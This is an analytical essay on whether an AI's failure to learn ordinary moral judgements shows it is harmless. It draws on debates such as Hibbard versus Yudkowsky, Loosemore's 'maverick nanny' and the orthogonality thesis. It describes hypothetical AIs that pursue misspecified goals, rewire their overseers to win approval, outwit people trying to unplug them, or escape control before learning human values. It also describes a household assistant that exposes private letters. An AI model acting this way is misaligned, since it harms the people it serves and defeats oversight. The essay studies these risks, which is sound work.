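# Whether moral competence requires general intelligence, and whether weak AI systems pose less risk

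## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. Researchers in the field disagree about how intelligence and morality are related in machines, including in systems that fail at morality in some obvious way. Some people find such a failure alarming, while others find it reassuring because a machine that cannot learn what any ten-year-old knows about right and wrong seems too unintelligent to do much damage.

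Suppose a family has a household assistant, a program that answers questions, sorts the post and runs the appliances. One evening it reads out passages from the daughter's diary. Her mother tells it that reading someone's diary is wrong because a diary is private. The assistant leaves the diary alone from then on, but a week later it opens the daughter's letters and summarises them at dinner. The mother explains several more times, in different words, but the assistant never works out that the same reason applies to letters. Does this failure show that the assistant is harmless?

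The case for answering yes has five steps:

1. Whatever has general intelligence can learn ordinary moral judgements from dialogue.
2. This system cannot learn them from dialogue.
3. So this system lacks general intelligence.
4. Whatever lacks general intelligence is not dangerous.
5. So this system is not dangerous.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. Ordinary moral judgements are verdicts on everyday conduct that most competent adults in a community share, for instance that breaking a promise for convenience is wrong. People usually put the argument more loosely than the five steps do. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, lists a similar objection, that an AI as capable as the worriers describe would not make dumb mistakes. The survey replies that an AI could be very good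 at achieving its goals without sharing humanity's goals. This reply does not refute the five steps, because they concern what a system is able to do rather than what it aims at.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1, 2 and 4 has to accept step 5. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 in the same way that, if every mammal breathes air and this creature does not, it is not a mammal. Step 4 then leads from "lacks general intelligence" to "not dangerous". In symbols, with G for general intelligence, M for the ability to learn ordinary moral judgements and D for danger, the premises are G → M, not-M and not-G → not-D. The last of these is equivalent to D → G, so steps 1 and 4 together give D → G → M, which means that anything dangerous can learn ordinary moral judgements. A single dangerous machine that could not learn them would refute step 1 if it had general intelligence, and step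 4 if it did not.

The argument depends mainly on steps 1 and 4, which cover every system that anyone could build. Step 2 is an observation about one system, and people can check it by talking to that system with some care.

### What "intelligence" means

The word "intelligence" has at least two meanings in this debate, and confusing them can make an argument invalid. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this objection to a different argument, the standard one for thinking that AI could end the human species. One premise is that AI far more intelligent than people would escape human control, which they think is true of general intelligence. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they think is true only of instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to any given goal. If they are right, the two premises use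 "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion does not follow from them.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a chess program, which finds strong moves, and an adult playing chess with a small child. The adult can find moves too, but she can also decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which problem the army now faces. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is the foot soldier's kind of ability.

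General and instrumental intelligence may not be separate things. Müller and Cannon allow that general intelligence may contain instrumental intelligence as a part. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a counterexample.

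The diary argument is open to the same fault, however that dispute is settled. If "general intelligence" covers everything a normal adult mind can do, including reflecting on goals and weighing moral reasons, step 1 is nearly true by definition. But step 3 then means only that the assistant lacks at least one of these abilities, and step 4 has to hold even for a system that plans, persuades and writes software as well as any specialist but cannot weigh moral reasons. Few people would call that system harmless. If the phrase means only broad problem-solving ability, step 4 is more plausible, but step 1 needs evidence, because the definition doesn't establish that moral learning comes with broad problem-solving. A defender of the argument has to use the same reading in every step.

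A weak system is one without general intelligence. It may be narrow, meaning that it works in a single domain. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human. The word "weak" is therefore slightly misleading, since a weak system can be superhuman in its domain. A weak system may also be poor at most tasks. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could exchange sentences with a user about anything but understood none of it. Bostrom mentions it as a simple system to which people ascribe far more mind than it has.

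Language models are harder to classify as narrow or general. Developers train a language model to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on one, and the household assistant presumably would too. A language model can translate a letter, draft a contract and correct a computer program, so it is not narrow in the way AlphaGo is. Whether it has general intelligence depends on how broadly one defines the term, and people who define it differently will disagree about whether step 4 applies to it.

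### The sufficiency claim and the necessity claim

Step 1 is the sufficiency claim that anything with general intelligence can learn ordinary moral judgements. It is easy to confuse with the necessity claim that only something with general intelligence can be morally competent. Training as a surgeon is sufficient for knowing where the liver is, but it isn't necessary, because butchers know too.

Moral competence is the ability to reach morally appropriate judgements because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, whatever produces them. The University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes the philosopher Joshua May on the difference: "You can perform well but not understand." When the assistant stopped reading the diary, its performance improved. If it had understood that privacy was the reason to stop, it would have left the letters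 alone too. Step 1 is about learning to understand such reasons.

Crossing general intelligence with moral competence gives four kinds of system:

| | Morally competent | Not morally competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Has general intelligence** | Most human adults | Empty if the sufficiency claim is true |
| **Lacks general intelligence** | Empty if the necessity claim is true | A chess program |

The argument works by elimination. The assistant is not morally competent, so it belongs in the right-hand column. If the sufficiency claim is true, the upper cell of that column is empty, so the assistant must be in the lower one. By step 4, nothing in the lower row is dangerous.

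The diary argument does not depend on the lower left cell. A program that could only judge disputes about privacy, but judged them well and for the right reasons, would belong there. It would refute the necessity claim, and it would matter a good deal to anyone hoping to screen other machines' decisions with a small, specialised moral checker. A system in the upper right cell, one that was brilliant in general but to which nobody could explain privacy, would weaken the diary argument.

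*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) separates two things people might mean when they call human values hard for an AI to learn. They might mean that values are hard only in the way that everything about building an AI is hard, in which case a system that had mastered the rest would probably master values too. Or they might mean that values are hard in some additional way, in which case a system could do well at everything else and still do poorly on values. Bostrom allows for a more radical version of the second view. He writes that even if there are objective moral facts, an agent might have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack some faculty needed to comprehend them fully.

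This is weaker evidence against step 1 than it looks. Bostrom describes a possible agent that nobody has yet produced. He is also talking about instrumental intelligence, so his agent is a counterexample only if "general intelligence" means broad problem-solving. And ordinary moral judgements don't require insight into objective moral facts. People in this family's community object to having their letters read because letters are private. Both the objection and the reason for it are facts about people, which a system might learn much as it learns grammar or table manners. The sufficiency claim is most plausible when it requires a system only to learn facts like these.

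### The companion claim

Suppose the assistant does make the connection. After one conversation about the diary, it leaves letters, text messages and medical records alone, and can explain why. The family may well conclude that it is safe. This is the companion claim, that a system is safe if it learns ordinary moral judgements.

Steps 1 to 5 do not support the conclusion that a system able to learn ordinary moral judgements is not dangerous. Steps 1 and 4 imply at most that every dangerous system can learn them. That inference would be like concluding that people who can write are not forgers because every forger can write. If anything, the argument points the other way. Its premises imply that a system unable to learn these judgements is not dangerous, so the assistant's success removes one reason for reassurance without supplying another.

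The missing element is moral motivation, which means being moved to act by one's moral judgements. A con artist knows that cheating pensioners is wrong, and his understanding of what honest people expect of one another helps him do it.

For machines, the best-known statement of the gap is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom, who named the thesis, imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. He allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not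 how likely they are or how hard they would be to build.

The orthogonality thesis and step 1 can both be true. A paperclip maximiser could learn every ordinary moral judgement, because the knowledge would help it predict people, and still go on making paperclips. In a similar example from Häggström, an AI whose only goal is to win at Go might correctly work out that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, and still proceed, because the Ten Commandments have no bearing on how many games it wins. He distinguishes between being able to consider whether a claim is true, being able to conclude that it is true, and caring about it. Step 1 requires a system to be able to consider a moral judgement and arrive at it, while the companion claim requires the system to care about it.

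In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that expecting every highly intelligent agent to be moral requires three assumptions: that moral claims can be true or false and reason can discover which, that the true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them, and that AIs which know about morality will base their decisions on it. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three. The household case needs only the third, because the assistant is learning what its own family and their neighbours already think rather than discovering moral truths. But passing a test of moral knowledge does not establish that the assistant will act on that knowledge. Müller and Cannon are more hopeful on this point, since people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, and they see no reason why a general intelligence could not do the same.

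### What "cannot learn" and "dangerous" have to mean

Step 2 is the claim that the system *cannot* learn. A child who grows up in a house where everyone opens everyone's post will see nothing wrong with it because nobody taught her otherwise, which doesn't show whether she could learn. The same is true of a machine trained only on tax law. An assistant that lost its record of every conversation overnight would fail with the letters the next morning because it couldn't remember, which is a different defect.

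A system may also fail because it does not notice a morally relevant fact. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with newly written scenarios that mixed morally relevant features with irrelevant details. Several language models did significantly worse than humans at picking out the relevant features. A model with that fault might read the daughter's letters because it had not noticed whose name was on the envelope, but apply the privacy rule correctly once somebody pointed out the name. So a failure supports step 2 only if someone has made a real attempt to teach the system and has checked that it took in the facts of the case. The mother in the example has done some of this. If a family gave up after one try, the failure would be very weak evidence for step 2.

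"Dangerous" also has two meanings, and step 4 makes a very different claim under each. A system may be dangerous because it can cause serious harm, such as killing, injuring or ruining people, or because it can take control from people, so that they can no longer stop or correct it. Bundy (2016) argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these machines threaten individual humans but not humanity. On his view, step 4 is false if "dangerous" means able to do serious harm, but something close to it is true if "dangerous" means able to take control.

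Müller and Cannon take a similar position. They ask how a chess program, which has no information about the world beyond the board, could become a threat to the human species. But they also conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design it or use it badly. *AI Risk Skepticism* gives a simpler example, classing computer viruses as malevolent AIs of very low capability. Whether or not a virus counts as an AI, it has no general intelligence, and switching it off is not always practical.

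An AI can also harm people without being hostile to them, merely by not caring about some of the things they care about. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* calls this the Indifference Thesis. The household assistant bears the daughter no ill will. But if she receives a letter from a refuge for victims of domestic violence, and the assistant summarises it at dinner in front of the man she is planning to leave, the consequences could be as bad as if it had meant to harm her.

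Step 4 is easiest to defend as a claim about taking control. But then the family can conclude from step 5 only that the assistant will not take over. They would need step 4 to be true of serious harm before letting the assistant keep sorting the post, and the letter from the refuge is already a reason to doubt that it is.

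## The case that a dangerous AI would have to understand ordinary morality

Several writers have argued that a machine clever enough to threaten people would have to understand something as simple as what makes them happy. If they are right, their argument supports step 1 of the diary argument, the sufficiency claim. They were writing about imaginary machines of enormous power, not household assistants, and most of them went further and argued that such a machine would be safe. But their reasons for expecting intelligence to bring moral understanding would apply to the assistant too.

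### The smiley-face dispute

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as fixed values, so that human happiness would act as a reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a powerful enough machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because each one would register as a smile.

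In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that the example contradicts itself, because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Even simple neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, can learn that difference. Hibbard reasons, as in step 1, that whatever can do the hard thing can surely do the easy one.

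Yudkowsky replies that being able to tell two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to Hibbard, he agrees that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face simply by comparing the dots in the two pictures. But the dots don't determine whether a picture should count as a smile. Suppose the machine's training examples are three human smiles marked as good and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad, and years later it comes across a smiley. A rule that counts only human smiles as good fits all the training examples, but so does a rule that counts smileys as well.

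Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) calculates how many sorting rules fit a set of labelled pictures. A black-and-white picture measuring 256 dots by 256 has 65,536 dots, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A sorting rule gives a yes or a no for every picture, so there are 2ᴺ possible rules. A million labelled pictures fix the rule's answers for those million and leave the rest open, so 2 to the power of (N − 1,000,000) rules still fit. The way the machine generalises determines which of these rules it learns.

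Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story he does not vouch for. In it, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of woods with camouflaged tanks and 50 of woods without. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. According to Yudkowsky, a network the size of a planet would have failed the same way if trained on the same photographs.

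The household assistant has this kind of problem. It can tell a diary from a letter, but unlike the mother, it does not class both as private. If Yudkowsky is right, more computing power alone would not fix that.

This is weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim than it first appears, because the same arithmetic applies to every concept. There are just as many rules for sorting pictures into bridges and non-bridges. A machine that could run a galaxy must have learned thousands of concepts from limited examples, so it must generalise well in most areas, and Yudkowsky has to explain why it would do so with bridges but not with smiles. His reason is that the border of "smile" depends on what people want the concept for. Somebody sorting paintings might count the Mona Lisa as smiling, while somebody who wants people to be happy will not accept a painted smile. A machine that has seen only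 labelled faces has no information about that purpose, but a generally intelligent system could presumably get it in another way, such as by asking.

In a June 2006 message, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether the smiley-face machine was meant to be a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, meaning a failure to have goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about friendliness. So the machine that covers the galaxy in smileys could still learn what people call a smile. It could have one rule that fixes its goals and a second, quite accurate rule for predicting what people will say about a picture. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction, but it is not a counterexample to step 1.

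A machine revises its goals only if something in its design makes it do so, so having the accurate rule would not by itself lead such a machine to correct the bad one. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine* traces the opposite expectation to a mistaken picture of programming, in which the programmer hands instructions to a little ghost inside the computer and the ghost decides how to follow them. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point to Hibbard, writing that "The AI *is* the code." One of the essay's examples is a student whose program printed a total before calculating it. The student thought the computer should have put the instructions in the right order because it was obvious what he wanted, but the program contained nothing that would reorder them.

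Yudkowsky adds that while the machine is weak, it cannot produce microscopic smileys, so nobody has occasion to mark one as wrong. By the time it can produce them, trillions of tiny smiles far outweigh the programmers' frowns. He and Hibbard had argued over an earlier version of this in 2003. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes a message in which Yudkowsky worried about "tiny little micromachined mannequins" and said that the machine would seem to work until it was strong enough to make them.

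None of this rules out a design that does correct itself. By 2004 Hibbard no longer wanted to fix the machine's concept of happiness in advance. He wanted the machine to keep relearning it, with people's agreement as the reward. In his message of June 2006 he also asked Yudkowsky to consider a harder case, a machine that reads human emotions as accurately as any person does, gains nothing by killing unhappy people, and has a model of what makes each individual happy in the long run. Yudkowsky replied that rewarding the machine with people's agreement would only replace the smileys with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He declined to take up the harder case, saying it was the wrong approach altogether and had no bearing on his criticism. He may have been right, but as a result the two of them never worked through the version in which the machine understands people best.

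### Loosemore's nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side and tried to explain why anyone finds such scenarios plausible. The nanny, which comes from a magazine article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is an all-powerful computer instructed to maximise human pleasure. It puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore says that anyone who believes in the nanny has to believe that a machine is too intelligent for anyone to stop and yet thinks benevolence is compatible with doing something to people violently against their will, though we would question the sanity of a human who proposed the drip.

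An obvious safeguard is checking code, which compares each of the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered this and called it an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might find it easiest to rewire their brains so that they said yes. Loosemore asks why the machine would not check with them before doing the rewiring. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he argues that the scenario works only if efficiency overrides every other instruction, and that a designer could give efficiency a lower priority. This is a reasonable point about design, but it shows only how to build one well-behaved machine. The sufficiency claim is about every machine with general intelligence, including those whose designers left out the checking code or got it wrong.

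Loosemore argues that the pessimists have one kind of machine in mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as symbols that stand for things in the world. It combines these symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements by rules. Its goals are also statements, and it chooses the action it expects to score highest by a formula. One badly worded goal can therefore make the whole machine go wrong.

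He contrasts this with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which the basic elements need not stand for anything in particular. They keep adjusting to one another until together they satisfy as many as possible of a large number of weak constraints. Choosing the date of a family party is a little like this. An aunt prefers Sundays, a cousin works nights and the hall is cheaper in March. No single preference decides the date, but a date that nearly everyone hates will be rejected. In a machine that worked this way, the goal of making people happy would be one constraint among many. People's refusals, their terror of the drip and everything they have ever written about hollow pleasures would count against the plan.

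Loosemore counts no working examples of the logical design at or near human level, and about seven billion of the other, all of them human beings. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know how a logical superintelligence must behave. It supports step 1 less well, because humans also have human bodies and upbringings, and either might explain why they understand one another. A language model resembles his second design more than his first, in that its knowledge is spread over a vast number of weights with no clear individual meanings. So the symbolic machine he attacked is no longer the obvious one to worry about.

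The paper centres on what Loosemore calls the doctrine of logical infallibility, according to which the machine, once it has reached a conclusion, never considers that its reasoning might be wrong, whatever the evidence. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that new information can overturn old beliefs, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short. It would know it was fallible and yet act as though it were not. Loosemore thinks that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could not tolerate this contradiction and would probably redesign itself to take more context into account. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its drip plan results from a design error, and says the scenario makes sense only if the nanny answers "I don't care."

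Loosemore's description of his opponents is partly fair. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, features a Golem Genie that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, which sounds like the literal-minded machine he describes. Muehlhauser and Helm also expect an AI whose goals take the form of a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each state of affairs. A utility function is one part of Canonical Logical AI, but a machine could have one without storing its knowledge as symbols or treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt.

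A more serious problem is that the nanny could be wrong about two different things. It might be wrong that the drip produces the most pleasure, and Loosemore is right to insist that a fallible reasoner should take that possibility seriously. But the programmers are complaining that they gave it the wrong goal, and the nanny can agree with them without changing any of its beliefs. A yacht salesman who learns that the founder meant the firm to build lifeboats may well believe it and go on selling yachts. "I don't care" would then be a true statement about the nanny's goals rather than a refusal to look at evidence, so the scenario doesn't depend on the doctrine of logical infallibility.

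The paper fails as an argument for safety, but it does better as an argument that a dangerous machine would *understand* what people want. Loosemore made this case more sharply in online discussion. To take over, a machine would have to outwit the people trying to unplug it. It would have to guess their plans, know what they would believe and catch what they left unsaid. Those tasks draw on the same grasp of context as realising that people expect some say in what makes them happy. Loosemore thought that anyone who believed a machine could pass every other test of this kind and fail this one should explain why. He denied that he was saying "too dumb to understand friendliness, so too dumb to be dangerous". He was objecting that nobody had explained how such gross incoherence could stay confined to one subject.

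Kaj Sotala, who had defended some of the pessimistic scenarios, largely accepted the complaint. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala imagines programmers testing an AI by asking it to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, write a sonnet and discuss the sonnet's first line. Each request takes some understanding of what the programmers have in mind. An AI that interpreted "make people happy" as an instruction to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it would probably also have written a sonnet when asked to stack the blocks, and the programmers would have noticed the problem long before the AI had any power.

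This is a good reason to expect some connection between moral understanding and a system's other abilities, but not an exact match. The language models that Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested would have no trouble with the sonnet, yet several did significantly worse than people at picking out the morally relevant features of a scenario. This is a much less serious failure than proposing the dopamine drip, but it suggests that a system can be generally fluent and still relatively weak on morality.

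Sotala once believed something stronger, but came to hold only what he called the Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He changed his mind partly because of the finding that a program trained on a fairly simple language task, such as judging whether English sentences are valid, picks up many regularities of the world as a side effect. This made the complexity of human concepts seem less of an obstacle. His remaining doubts concern what people might have that a machine would lack, and his main example is emotional empathy.

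He describes someone with strong psychopathic traits who had told him about growing up without it. Until rather late in life, this person thought crying was a strategy people used to get sympathy. This person was still socially successful, even charismatic, and only realised that people who cry are really in pain when a partner was sobbing in their arms.

This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it answers part of Loosemore's challenge. The person passed demanding social tests for years while badly mistaken about why other people behaved as they did. A machine might likewise handle its engineers without understanding what matters to them. The story also supports step 1, because the person did learn in the end. Sotala expects that a superintelligent AI would eventually learn too, but he points out that this would not help if it had already settled on other values.

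### Whether intelligence comes with values

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Mitchell makes the bolder claim that nothing could be generally intelligent without common sense, values and a feel for social situations. She was responding to another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, who had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks this misunderstands intelligence. She argues that human intelligence includes emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that these parts are hard to separate. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with the rest of its intelligence, by living among people, and its common sense, values and social sense would restrain how it pursued those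 goals.

Mitchell's view goes well beyond the sufficiency claim, which requires only that a system be able to learn what people judge right and wrong. Mitchell holds that the system must also have values of its own that restrain it. If that were true, it would establish step 1 and a good part of the companion claim, since a system that acts on the moral judgements of the people around it is much safer than one that merely knows them.

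Mitchell admits that she cannot prove it. Her evidence is what human intelligence is like, but humans acquired their abilities together, through a shared evolution and a long childhood. Everyone who can do algebra also sleeps, but it doesn't follow that algebra requires sleep. She also borrows a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered that it might not, because its thoughts might have no access to its own circuits, just as people can't load a grocery bill into their neurons. She uses the example to cast doubt on whether a machine could combine human flexibility with mechanical speed. But a thinking computer could add fast by using a calculator, as people do.

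Russell argues the opposite in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which answers a similar claim by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The article came out earlier in the same month as Mitchell's, so it is not a reply to her. Brooks had said that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answers that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well, but if its goal omits something that people value, damage to that thing does not count against a plan. Similarly, he says, making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

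So Russell doesn't dispute that an intelligent machine could learn what people object to. He and Brooks disagree about whether that knowledge would change what the machine does, and Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hibbard is much the same. The best-known opponents of the optimistic view mostly don't challenge step 1.

Russell's car example does not prove Mitchell wrong, however. A car's passengers supply its destination from outside, and she doubts that anyone could supply a general intelligence's goals that way. Until somebody builds the kind of machine she has in mind, both are relying largely on intuition. Her argument gives much more reason to expect moral learning in machines that grow up among people than in machines that do not.

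### Making the claim true by definition

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) gives a much shorter argument for step 1. Lu takes artificial general intelligence to mean AI that can perform a wide range of the non-physical tasks that people perform, and *competent* general intelligence to mean AI that outperforms 50 to 99 per cent of skilled adults on them. Lu says morality is also a cognitive task, so an AI must be at least as good at it as the average human to count as a competent general intelligence.

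A wide range of tasks need not include every task, though. A tone-deaf person can still be generally intelligent, and a machine might do most of what people do but be hopeless at morality. Lu therefore has to stipulate that moral ability belongs on the list, and does so on the grounds that it is a significant part of being a person and that moral tasks are a significant part of everyday thinking. The list includes moral reasoning, the capacity to revise one's moral framework, and moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right and so comes close to building good intentions into the definition of intelligence.

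This definition is legitimate and may be useful for some purposes, but it cannot support the diary argument. Let B stand for broad problem-solving ability, and let M still stand for the ability to learn ordinary moral judgements. If general intelligence means B and M together, then step 1 means only that whatever has both B and M has M, which is true but gives us no information about any machine.

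Step 4 is now the claim that whatever lacks B *or* lacks M is not dangerous, which implies that whatever lacks M is not dangerous. Combined with the observation that the assistant cannot learn ordinary moral judgements, this gives the conclusion without step 1. Because of the definition, the argument now depends on step 4 being true even of a highly capable machine whose only gap is a moral one. The definition does not make such a machine safe, just as refusing to call people drivers until they have learned the highway code does not stop them from running someone over.

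Loosemore made a similar complaint against the other side, accusing the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter of defining away the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" so that people could call a single-minded optimiser intelligent however absurdly it behaved. His objection applies equally to definitions of intelligence that include morality. A machine can do the same things to people whether or not we call it intelligent.

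### An engineer that has never met anyone

Testing the sufficiency claim therefore requires a machine that is clearly generally intelligent but may or may not understand morality. One example is a hypothetical agent that knows only mathematics, natural science and engineering. It designs turbines, discovers catalysts and teaches itself new branches of physics when a problem requires them. It has never read a novel or discussed anyone's feelings. It knows that humans exist but little else about them.

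Most of the arguments for step 1 are weaker for this agent. Mitchell expects values to develop in a machine embedded in human society, and this agent isn't embedded in one. Loosemore's swarm design takes account of a great deal of context, but only the context it has, and nothing in the agent's training counts against the dopamine drip. Sotala's programmers would notice nothing wrong as long as they worked only on turbines. Hibbard could still say that the agent would be able to tell a smiley from a human face, but it wouldn't understand why the difference mattered to anyone.

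In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI sees correctly labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. It still could not decide whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long public dispute over that question. The Greeks had no patients who went on breathing with most of the brain gone, so the considerations that matter in her case played no part in the labelling, and no amount of intelligence will extract them from the pictures. Competent adults disagreed about Schiavo, so her case is not a fair test of ordinary moral judgement. But the engineering agent has the same problem even with the diary, because nothing it has learned about turbines bears on what a girl might want to keep from her mother.

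The agent could still learn through conversation what its training left out, which restores some support for the sufficiency claim. By assumption, it can learn new and unrelated domains, and what people mind is one of them. Someone could explain to it what a family is, what embarrassment is like, and why people tell some things to one person and not to another. It might need months to learn what a child brought up in a household learns in an afternoon, and if empathy turns out to be indispensable, it might get every verdict right without quite grasping the reasons. But nobody has given a convincing reason why a system that can master quantum chemistry could never learn that letters are private. Step 1 is therefore plausible, though unproven, as a claim about what such a system could learn in principle.

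The claim is much less plausible if it is about what the system will have learned by the time it can do harm, because a system can easily become dangerous before it has learned morality. Sotala gives the example of a toddler who becomes a super-genius but keeps a toddler's values. An AI might likewise gain intelligence so quickly that it escapes human control before anyone has finished teaching it. Sotala contrasts this with a more hopeful proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the Value Learning Thesis. It holds that a system will very likely come to act on human values if it has little computing power to spare and people teach it consistently and thoroughly while its intelligence rises from below the human level to roughly the human level. Even if Goertzel is right, the engineering agent does not meet these conditions, because it is already brilliant and no one has started teaching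 it human values.

How much the order matters depends on the kind of danger. An agent can cause serious harm with very little knowledge of people. If it runs a chemical works, it has to know what the valves do, but it can poison the neighbours without knowing that they would object. Taking control from people requires more knowledge of them because they will resist, so Loosemore's challenge has some force here. An agent that can foresee how its operators will react to a plan has probably already learned a good deal about what they mind. Even so, Sotala's acquaintance was charming for years while holding a false theory about crying.

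The difference between being able to learn and having learned also matters for the mother, who has seen only that the assistant has not learned so far. If she had the engineering agent at home instead, it too might fail to learn after several patient explanations, and by steps 1 to 5 she would wrongly conclude that it was not dangerous. To rule out that mistake, step 1 would have to include a time limit, so that anything with general intelligence learns an ordinary moral judgement within, say, ten conversations. Hibbard, Loosemore and Mitchell give no reason to believe that, and Lu could guarantee it only by making the time limit part of the definition.

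## What moral competence is and how conversation can test it

Step 2 of the diary argument is that the assistant cannot learn ordinary moral judgements. This claim is based on a test that the mother improvised at home. She explained why the diary was private and then waited to see what happened to the letters. A better test requires knowing what it should detect.

The test has to distinguish moral competence from mere performance. A shop worker who approves every refund treats honest customers correctly, but not because they are honest, and he approves dishonest customers' refunds too. His manager can discover this only by looking at how he handles both kinds of customer.

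Moral competence differs from moral agency, which is the capacity to act on moral judgements, and from moral responsibility, which is being a proper target of praise or blame. A program that answers letters to an advice column could be competent without acting on its advice. A seven-year-old may know that taking another child's bicycle is wrong and still be too young for most courts to convict.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents often assumed that people could inspect how a machine worked. Language models are opaque and their outputs vary by chance, so he proposes ten criteria for how a system functions, including moral concordance and context sensitivity. Meeting such criteria need not settle who is to blame for what a system does. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, write about what a model ought to do, but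 they place any guilt or blame on its user or developer.

Some psychologists use "moral competence" more narrowly. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, the term means deliberating consistently about ethical problems according to psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The study measures this with a test by Georg Lind, which has two dilemmas with twelve statements each. The mother could not learn from a good score on that test whether her assistant can work out that letters are private.

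The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz divide the moral competence a robot would need to live among people into five parts. The robot needs norms, its community's rules about what people may and may not do. It needs a moral vocabulary, including words such as "unfair" and "promise". It needs judgement to apply the norms to what somebody has done, and decision-making to apply them to what it is about to do. It also needs moral communication, which includes explaining, objecting and apologising.

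The mother can examine most of these by talking to the assistant. She can ask it what the rules of the house are, check whether it uses the word "private" as the family does, and give it cases to judge. Its explanations let her examine its moral communication. Decision-making is the exception, because a conversation shows only what the assistant says it would do with an unopened letter.

Judgement is also easier in conversation than in life. When the mother says that Tom read his sister's diary, she has already picked out the one fact that matters from everything that happened in the house that day.

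### Why right answers are not enough

One way to evaluate a machine's moral answers is the moral Turing test, adapted from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a person in conversation. Judges who do not know which answers come from a machine try to pick out the human ones, or say which answers are more ethical. Aharoni, Fernandes, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version in which people guessed the source of the answers. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found tests of this type in only 7, several of which reported that people rated a model's moral reasoning as equal to or better than a human's.

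These results are now of historical interest, because fluent moral advice from a language model is no longer surprising. They also measure only performance. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compare a system that predicts moral verdicts to one that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. If most people believe that division always makes a number smaller, a perfect predictor will give the same wrong answer, so its accuracy as a predictor doesn't make it good at arithmetic.

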